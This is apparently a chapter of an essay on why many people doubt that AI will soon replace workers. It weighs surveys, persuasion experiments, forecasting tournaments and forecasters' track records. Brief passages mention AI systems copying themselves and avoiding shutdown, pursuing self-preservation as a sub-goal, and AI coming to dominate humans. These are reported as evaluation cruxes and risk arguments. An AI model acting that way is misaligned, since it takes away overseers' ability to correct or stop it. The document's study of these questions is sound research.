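Many people are wrong about how chatbots produce answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Although 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Only 28% correctly said that a chatbot predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

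Using chatbots does not seem to correct these mistakes. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. About half of all respondents knew that chatbots make things up, and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know it.

It is hard to tell which way such mistakes push people's forecasts. Someone who imagines a chatbot as a database may conclude that AI can only repeat what people have already written, and so could never do a job that requires new answers. But Mishra worries that the same belief makes people trust chatbots too much, because they take invented text for verified fact. The correct answer can also encourage doubt, since people often dismiss AI by saying "it only predicts the next word." That description also leaves out the reinforcement learning to which Karpathy attributes much of the recent progress. Correcting the 45% would therefore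 not necessarily change when they expect AI to replace workers.

### Do better-informed people expect AI sooner?

Knowledge of what AI can already do is more clearly linked to expectations. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey tested respondents with 16 questions about AI's current abilities. It also asked whether they expected someone to develop expert-level AI, defined as autonomous systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Among the highest scorers, 86% did, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers.

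Education explains little of this difference. College graduates were 8 percentage points more likely than other people to expect expert-level AI, and the share of graduates was 31 points higher in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring one. Education alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points, far less than the 27 points the survey found. Careless answering could explain more, because someone who clicks at random will score badly on the test and also give a random answer about the future. The question was also about whether anyone would develop such AI or something, such as government action, would prevent it, not about when it would be developed.

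The pattern was different when the same people rated their own knowledge. Among those who claimed no knowledge, 65% thought expert-level AI was likely. The share rose to 78% among those who claimed a working knowledge, but was 71% among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert. Self-ratings partly measure confidence, and they can be too modest. Loakman and Lin cite a 2020 Australian study in which most people understood AI well enough even if they said they knew little about it.

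The Swedish survey also relied on self-ratings. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that Swedes who claimed good knowledge of AI were more likely to expect it to matter. After allowing for education, age and gender, the ratio of optimists to sceptics was 2.78 times as high among them as among those who did not claim such knowledge. But the "optimists" expected mainly benefits from AI, not necessarily AI that could do every job. Among Swedes who did expect AI to do every job, self-rated knowledge had almost no correlation with the date they gave (0.019, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so those who felt informed did not expect it any sooner.

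Even a strong correlation would not show that information changes forecasts, because enthusiasts look for information. Suppose 100 people expect human-replacing AI soon and 100 do not. Sixty of the believers and twenty of the doubters read up on the subject, and the reading changes nobody's mind. A pollster would still find that 75% of the 80 readers expect such AI soon, compared with 33% of the 120 non-readers.

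A job can create the same pattern if software companies hire people who are excited about AI and then give them the best systems. Selection can also hide a real effect. If doubters read about AI to argue against it, informed people may look no more convinced than anyone else, even though reading persuaded each of them a little. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to choose at random who receives the information.

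### The deficit model and its critics

People blamed public ignorance for doubts about science long before chatbots existed. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, which urged scientists to explain their work to the public in the hope that this would improve decisions and make the nation more prosperous. Critics thought such efforts assumed that the public doubts science because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will remove the doubt. They called this assumption the deficit model.

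The sociologist Brian Wynne challenged this assumption in "Misunderstood Misunderstanding" (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on their hills. Officials first played down the danger, then banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Their scientists had expected the soil to trap the caesium, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it kept passing into the grass. The scientists also tested a treatment on fenced-in sheep. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trial.

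Many farmers also suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, had caused some of the contamination, and they remembered official secrecy about the fire. The experts tended to treat these doubts as ignorance, but Wynne argued that the doubts rested on knowledge the scientists lacked and on a reasonable judgement of the institutions involved.

Large surveys support the deficit model somewhat more. "Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures" (2008), by Nick Allum and colleagues, combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts tended to have more favourable attitudes to science, but the relationship was weak and varied considerably between fields.

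Those surveys measured approval, and a person can know every relevant fact about a technology and still dislike it. Missing facts are a more plausible cause of a bad forecast, since a forecast is a claim about what will happen. But Wynne's point about the farmers' knowledge also applies to AI timelines. Predicting whether AI will replace hospital translators requires knowledge of both AI and hospitals. Martin, the invented translator, may know little about AI, but he knows far more than an AI researcher about what happens when a patient nods without having understood. Telling Martin about the newest model would fill the gap in his knowledge but not the gap in the researcher's.

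In a later article, "Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science" (2006), Wynne complained that institutions kept reviving the deficit model in new forms. When the public's supposed lack of facts no longer seemed a convincing explanation, they blamed its lack of trust or its poor grasp of how science works. Explanations of AI scepticism can shift in the same way. If doubters who have used the free chatbot must try the paid one, and those who have used the paid one must try it on code, no sceptic will ever count as informed. Anyone who blames missing information should therefore specify beforehand what doubters need to see and roughly how much it should change their forecast.

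### When it makes sense not to know

People can also have good reasons for not finding out. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that because a single vote almost never decides an election, a voter gains little from studying the candidates and may reasonably choose not to. This is known as rational ignorance. A person's forecast of when AI will arrive has even less effect on the outcome than a vote does, so the main benefit of improving the forecast is better personal planning.

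Suppose a woman thinks a weekend spent testing the newest systems has a one in a hundred chance of changing her career plans, and that the change would be worth $10,000 to her. The testing is then worth $100, and she may prefer to spend the time with her children. If the chance were one in ten, it would be worth $1,000.

The theory of rational ignorance predicts that people with more at stake will know more. Pew's figures weakly support this. Among adults under 50, who have more of their careers ahead of them, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, but younger people tend to take up new technology first anyway.

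The incomplete-information explanation also predicts uncertainty rather than firm disbelief, because someone who has not looked into a question has no good reason to be sure of the answer. This fits the third of Americans who told Pew they were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. It fits less well with the many Swedes who said "never", although their survey made them choose a side.

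People can make a sensible decision not to look for new evidence and still be left with a bad forecast, because they have to estimate the value of that evidence from the evidence they already have. Ingrid's forecast is 11%, so she thinks a weekend of testing is unlikely to change her plans, and she does not do it. Her forecast still rests on a mistake that a chatbot made in 2023. She is more likely to learn what current systems can do when her employer installs one than by testing one herself.

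## What happens when people are given information

If people doubt that AI will soon replace workers because they lack information, supplying it should change their forecasts. Researchers have given people a forecast, a short reading, a public talk or months of debate. Most of these studies measured something other than when people expected advanced AI to arrive, usually how much they worried about jobs or how likely they thought AI was to destroy humanity. The results are only indirect evidence about timeline scepticism, because people can change their views on extinction a great deal without changing their AI timelines.

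### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment closest to the question, randomly dividing 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

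Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which says that people's sense of distance in time shapes how they judge risks. If nearness makes a threat more alarming, the 2026 group should have worried most. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views.

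UC Merced's longer summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself about who worried more. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, and later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised their worry. The first statement conflicts with the abstract and is probably a mistake. The 2060 finding is compatible with the abstract, since a rise in one group can be enough to raise the pooled average. The researchers suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

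Even the second statement does not mean that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. A significant result is one that chance would rarely produce if there were no real effect, and one group's result can be significant while another's narrowly misses. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Chance can easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Comparing all three forecast groups with the control makes the estimate somewhat more precise, which may be why an effect appeared there. The safest conclusion is that reading a forecast raised worry a little, and that any difference the date made was too small for this study to detect.

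The forecasts may also have worried people without informing them. Reading that experts predict job losses reminds people that they could lose their own jobs, which can make them more anxious for the length of a survey.

People's own estimates of when AI will take jobs matter more for timeline scepticism, and these hardly changed. According to UC Merced, people who read about the rapid development of AI models predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the forecasts did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Menon and Zhang called these beliefs "stubborn". People were right not to change their estimates in response to the 2026 forecast, because AI had not replaced most teachers or nurses by late 2026.

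Zhang had reported the same policy result five years earlier. In the three experiments described in Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies that prepare workers for it. These policy views are weak evidence of what people believed about automation. Someone can accept that AI will take most jobs by 2030 and still oppose a universal basic income because she thinks the country could not afford it.

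### Short readings and an evening's talk

An argument gives doubters a reason to accept a forecast, which a date alone does not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested arguments on specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning research, and 111 took part. He randomly assigned each participant one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read. One, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained why advanced AI might not do what people want. Another, by Bill Joy, was an older warning, mostly about other technologies. The third, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI, served as a baseline.

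Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. One, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", is close to a question about timelines, though someone who thinks AGI is far away could still disagree because they worry about it anyway. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Before the reading, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce it.

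The readings made little difference. Concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly, but Field could not rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's passage had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some of the experts explained what they disliked about their passage. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, and pointed out that if the trend in computer chips continued forever, transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows. Another compared the reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which the expert summarized as the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a human. These experts understood the information and gave reasons for rejecting it. Rafael, the invented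 engineer who thinks current training methods will not produce good judgement, might have answered the same way.

Field still suspects that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of his experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of the correlation probably comes from AI safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary at work and may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

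A longer event with a different audience had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report how the audience's answers changed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. For the main question, which gave no date, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

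About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered both before and after it. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but their mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and it jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

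How much people changed their views depended on how familiar they said they had been with the arguments. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
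| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The incomplete-information explanation predicts this pattern, since an argument should have most effect on people who have not heard it. But it also predicts that people who had already heard a great deal would arrive with higher estimates than newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimates before the event. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher estimates than people who knew the subject well.

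Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or people who keep reading find good counterarguments. Newcomers willing to spend an evening on a book with that title may also have been unusually worried to begin with. The familiarity scores may be biased too, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed her mind might have concluded that she must have known little before.

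The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in one evening. People who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel they should give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares calculated a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but this only compares a tendency to move upwards with upward and downward moves being equally likely. Good arguments and social pressure would both push people upwards, so the ratio is not evidence for one over the other. Kestin and Soares also set the strength of the tendency to match the observed result, which makes the ratio as large as possible.

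The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. The event is therefore weak evidence of how people who think the whole subject is silly would respond. It also doesn't show whether anyone's timeline changed, because a listener could have left convinced that superhuman AI would kill everyone and still have expected it in 2090.

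### Months of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI gave people much more time to persuade one another. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists whom FRI found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

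For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and by video call, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's change was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

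The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times after eight weeks of work. Measured in doublings, the gap shrank only from 8.4 to 7.7.

The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, which FRI treats as moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding or a lack of effort. The sample was small, and FRI recruited these people because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled views might have changed their views more. Still, it seems unlikely that hearing the other side's case explained would be enough to persuade a superforecaster who has already spent 80 hours on the subject.

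In an earlier and longer tournament, specialists and superforecasters also failed to change each other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Karger and his colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views on questions too distant for them to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

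But ideal reasoners would also keep their views if they had already taken the other side's arguments into account. In that case, hearing those arguments repeated for four months should not change anyone's mind. The extreme long-range forecasts could also be sincere, because a person can think that AI is harmless for now and will be very dangerous in fifty years.

FRI's 2023 project produced the most useful results on timelines. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and dominate them at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

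Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to have such severe effects, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people after AI could do most mental work. They accepted the forecast of what AI would be able to do but rejected the predicted consequences, like someone who expects AI to be able to do most jobs but doubts that employers will use it. Showing these sceptics how capable AI had become would have confirmed what they already believed.

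The groups also began from different base rates. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned participants considered what usually happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both are relevant, but they lead to very different forecasts, and no fact about current AI systems determines how much weight each deserves.

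Much of the apparent disagreement about danger was about timing. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included harms less severe than extinction, such as very low human well-being, the median estimates of the probability were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group put most of this probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the whole period.

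The participants also searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An unlikely answer could have a larger effect, but the average change is small for a seven-year wait. Many measures of AI's abilities and its near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes.

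Theoretical arguments typically did not move the sceptics, but they said they would revise their forecasts if they saw dangerous abilities demonstrated in the real world. Both groups would also be strongly influenced if their own peers changed their minds. FRI thinks participants would be more likely to take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared than to simply conform.

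It is not unusual for experts to work together and still disagree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had collaborated with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said that someone had, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these collaborators had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held. FRI's participants could exchange arguments, but they could not run an experiment in 2023 to show what AI would do by 2100.

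### Nine months of news

People also receive information without any researcher supplying it. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast AI's impact on society by 2040. Between the two surveys, the average forecast on a ten-level scale rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

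Superforecasters had started at 7.50, below the experts' 7.86, and closed about half of that gap. They also moved further from the public, with the gap between the two groups doubling from 0.32 to 0.64. Each level covers a wide range, so an average shift of less than half a level can reflect a substantial change of opinion. Superforecasters most often picked level 7, that of credit cards, as the most likely in 2025, and level 8, that of electricity, in 2026. The share of experts who considered the electricity level most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

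Incomplete information could explain these differences. Superforecasters may have known less about AI than the experts in 2025 and learned more over the following months, while most of the public missed the news that changed the superforecasters' minds. The public may also have seen the same news and given it less weight. Or many of the public's answers may have been non-attitudes, given by people without a settled opinion, which would hide some of the real change in the average. But if everyone in the public with a settled opinion had changed their answers as much as the superforecasters did, more than four-fifths of the public's answers would have to be non-attitudes to reduce the average change from 0.39 to 0.07.

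Among the panellists who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A group's average can therefore rise even though many of its members have become more sceptical. Some of those who lowered their forecasts may have been disappointed by AI products, and others may have forgotten how they had answered nine months before.

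The panel shows that forecasts changed over a period full of AI news, but it can't show which news changed them. It had no comparison group that heard nothing about AI during the nine months. Panelists were also asked how much impact AI would have by a fixed year, not when human-replacing AI would arrive. The two are related, since someone who moves her date for human-replacing AI from 2045 to 2035 should expect AI to matter more by 2040.

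### Why a null result is ambiguous

Missing information could still explain people's doubts, even though participants in experiments like Menon and Zhang's hardly changed their answers after receiving information. Information can fail to change an answer for several reasons, and some of them are compatible with that explanation.

Suppose the four invented doubters were all in the group that read about 2030. Denise, who distrusts AI companies, does not believe the experts in the text, so her likelihood ratio is close to 1. Rafael has heard such forecasts many times and has already allowed for them, so it would be a mistake to count them again. Ingrid skims the text to finish the survey and a minute later can't remember which year it gave. Martin reads carefully and accepts that the experts understand AI, but he thinks they know nothing about hospital translation, so he does not change the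 date he gives for his own job.

The survey would record no effect for any of them. Denise and Martin took the information in and did not change their forecasts, which is evidence that a lack of this particular information does not explain their doubts. Rafael already knew it. Ingrid did not take it in, and it might have changed her forecast if she had, so her unchanged answer is not evidence either way. Researchers who know only that the average stayed the same cannot tell these cases apart.

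The researchers suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible. If so, many respondents resembled Denise. But many could also have resembled Rafael. The typical respondent to the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected human-level AI within five years, so a text that predicted transformative AI by 2030 may have roughly matched what she already thought.

An average can also stay the same because people have moved in opposite directions. Suppose half of a group expects human-replacing AI in 2030 and the other half in 2090, so that the average is 2060. Everyone reads that experts expect it in 2060 and moves a third of the way towards that date. The first half now says 2040 and the second half 2080. Everyone has changed their forecast by ten years and the gap between the two halves has shrunk by a third, but the average is still 2060. A researcher who looked only at the average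 would think these people had ignored the information.

The kind of information matters too. Menon and Zhang gave people a date, Field gave them a passage to read, and Soares gave them a talk. None of these studies showed people a current AI system doing several hours of work. Ingrid has never seen this, and FRI's sceptics said that seeing a more alarming version of it would affect them. A doubter who ignores a prediction might still respond to a demonstration, because she can judge it without trusting a forecaster.

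A short text that is the same for everyone is also a weak test of whether people can change their minds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory with relevant evidence. Belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. People had widely assumed that evidence could not change such beliefs, often because they thought that believers wanted to believe. If even these beliefs can change when evidence addresses a person's actual reasons, then it is poor evidence of motivated reasoning when a general message about AI doesn't change someone's mind.

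The comparison is limited because conspiracy theories often concern past events, where there are facts to check, while nobody can yet check what AI will do in 2035. A chatbot that addressed Martin's particular doubts might well persuade him that AI will soon replace hospital translators, but someone would have to examine its evidence to find out whether it had informed him or merely persuaded him.

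## Doubting the people who make the forecasts

Denise, the invented sceptic who distrusts AI companies, might argue that hardly anyone can check a forecast about AI replacing humans, so most people have to judge it by who makes it. She might add that the people who make the boldest forecasts gain if others believe them, and that people like them have been wrong before, so their word should change a listener's forecast very little.

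Many Americans share her distrust. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026 found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much". Only 3% trusted them a lot.

But people can distrust these leaders and still believe their forecasts. In the same poll 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% both had that concern and distrusted the leaders. Many of them presumably think the technology is powerful and the wrong people control it. In March, according to The Decoder, only 5% thought that the organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not. Neither question was about whether the companies' dates were believable.

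### What a listener can check

Denise is right that people cannot check the dates themselves. Nobody can confirm in 2026 that AI will have replaced most workers by 2030. When a company withholds its best evidence, even specialists have to guess. Anthropic, for example, withheld much of what METR's researchers saw.

Specialists also get little practice at this kind of forecast. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite research showing that experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out whether she was right. When Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions, they found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

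A listener can still check whether a speaker's earlier forecasts came true and whether the speaker gives reasons for the new one. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They meant this test for non-experts' predictions, but it also works for those of company heads. An argument from a published graph is just as good whoever makes it. If Musk gives only a date without reasons, a listener who ignores his name has nothing to assess.

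### How far a speaker's word should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI that can replace human workers will arrive within ten years. The head of an AI company then announces that it is near. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would say this if it were true and an 80% chance he would say it if it were false. Multiplying her initial odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, gives odds of about 0.28, so her forecast rises from 20% to about 22%.

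Suppose the announcement comes instead from an independent judge. She thinks the judge would make it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.15 if it were false. The ratio of 4 multiplies her odds, which become even, so her forecast rises to 50%. The company head is more likely than the judge to announce a true arrival, but his announcement is weak evidence because he would be almost as likely to announce a false one.

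The table also shows what she should believe if the speaker says such AI is not near, assuming each speaker always says either that it is near or that it is not.

| Speaker | Says "near" if true | Says "near" if false | Her forecast after "near" | Her forecast after "not near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Independent judge | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% | 11% |

Two people who start at 20% and hear the same words can therefore reach different estimates without either making a mistake. One may end at 22% because he thinks the speaker resembles the company head, and the other at 50% because he thinks the speaker resembles the judge. Knowing how often the speaker has raised false alarms could bring their estimates closer together.

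The table also shows that Denise should not ignore company heads altogether. If one admits that human-replacing AI is a long way off, she should halve her odds, because the admission goes against the company head's interests.

Distrust can justify ignoring an announcement, but it rarely justifies treating it as evidence of the opposite. If Denise lowers her estimate below 20% after company heads say that such AI is near, she must think they say so more often when it is false than when it is true, perhaps because they talk most about breakthroughs when they are short of money. If she is confident that AI will not replace most workers by 2030, she needs another reason, such as that technologies have rarely changed most jobs within a few years.

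Hearing the same forecast from several company heads adds less evidence than it seems to. If five of them made independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.125, the combined ratio would be 1.8 and the listener's estimate would rise to 31%. But if all five are appealing to the same investors, or have read the same test results, their announcements together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

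Evidence from outside the companies has the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods, including expert surveys and prediction markets. But experts and traders read much of the same news. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that repeated observations of AI progress depended heavily on a few sources.

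### Who gains from early dates

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Investors are more likely to accept such spending if they expect AI to do a large share of the world's work soon.

AI executives and investors also have an interest in not predicting mass job losses, because such predictions give voters a reason to want stricter regulation. Birnbaum reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly politicians and lobbying for light regulation. Amodei's warning of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market may have both impressed investors and alarmed voters, so his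 interests do not clearly explain why he gave it.

Some people who predict early dates do not sell AI. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The AI Futures Project gains attention and influence when people believe its forecasts, but Denise's objection to companies that need investors does not apply to it.

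### Early forecasts that failed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train radiologists in 2026. Neither man ran a company that needed investors, although Hinton worked part-time for Google. Experts can evidently expect such changes far too soon even without a strong financial motive.

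Bold forecasters are not typical of their field, though. A survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests most of his colleagues did not expect human-level AI by 2014. People remember Simon's forecast partly because it was so bold.

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass her during her career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the pattern weak evidence for this. They found no support for another popular theory, that researchers predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

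Many people also cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012) for its mistaken conclusion that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

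In Armstrong's new analysis, which appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Denise would expect this difference if people exaggerate the prospects of their own projects. But people who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it, and Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

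Today's boldest forecasts break with the old pattern. Amodei and Musk have named dates only a year or two away, which makes their forecasts easier to check. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, for example, has already proved wrong.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has compared predictions with results every year since 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, most of them made by company executives in about 2017. Eighteen had reached their deadlines by the end of 2025, and by his count all eighteen had failed.

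Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divides the first by the second. With no successes in 18 attempts, it gives the next such forecast a 1/20, or 5%, chance of coming true. But all of these executives were predicting the same technology at about the same time, so their forecasts were likely to fail together. If they count as a single failure, the rule gives 1/3, or 33%. Denise can justify a large discount from this record, but its size depends on whether she counts the failures separately or as one.

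Brooks also applies a strict standard. He had not expected a major US city to have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose where they are picked up and dropped off before 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like one, but he does not count it because remote staff help the cars when they get into trouble. This is a fair test of what the executives promised, but the distinction would matter little to a taxi driver who has lost passengers to Waymo.

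In most of his forecasts, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so being too optimistic can't make them wrong. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he calls his forecasts about humans on Mars wildly optimistic but still expects to score them as "not wrong". He also has a commercial interest. He contrasts Waymo's remote staff with his own company's warehouse robots, which operate without any. If Denise discounts what Altman says because he has something to sell, she should discount what Brooks says a little too.

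### Forecasts that proved too slow

Forecasters with nothing to sell have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU. They expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. It scored about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. FRI's experts and superforecasters also predicted that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad years later than it did.

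Extending a trend line would have worked better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale of ability and finds that a trend forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low.

One of the surprises shows how Denise might treat a company's claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%. OpenAI reported the 25% score itself. When Epoch AI, which created the test, tried the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, so OpenAI did not necessarily misreport anything. Denise would have had good reason to discount the announcement, but even 10% was five times the old record, so she should not have ignored it.

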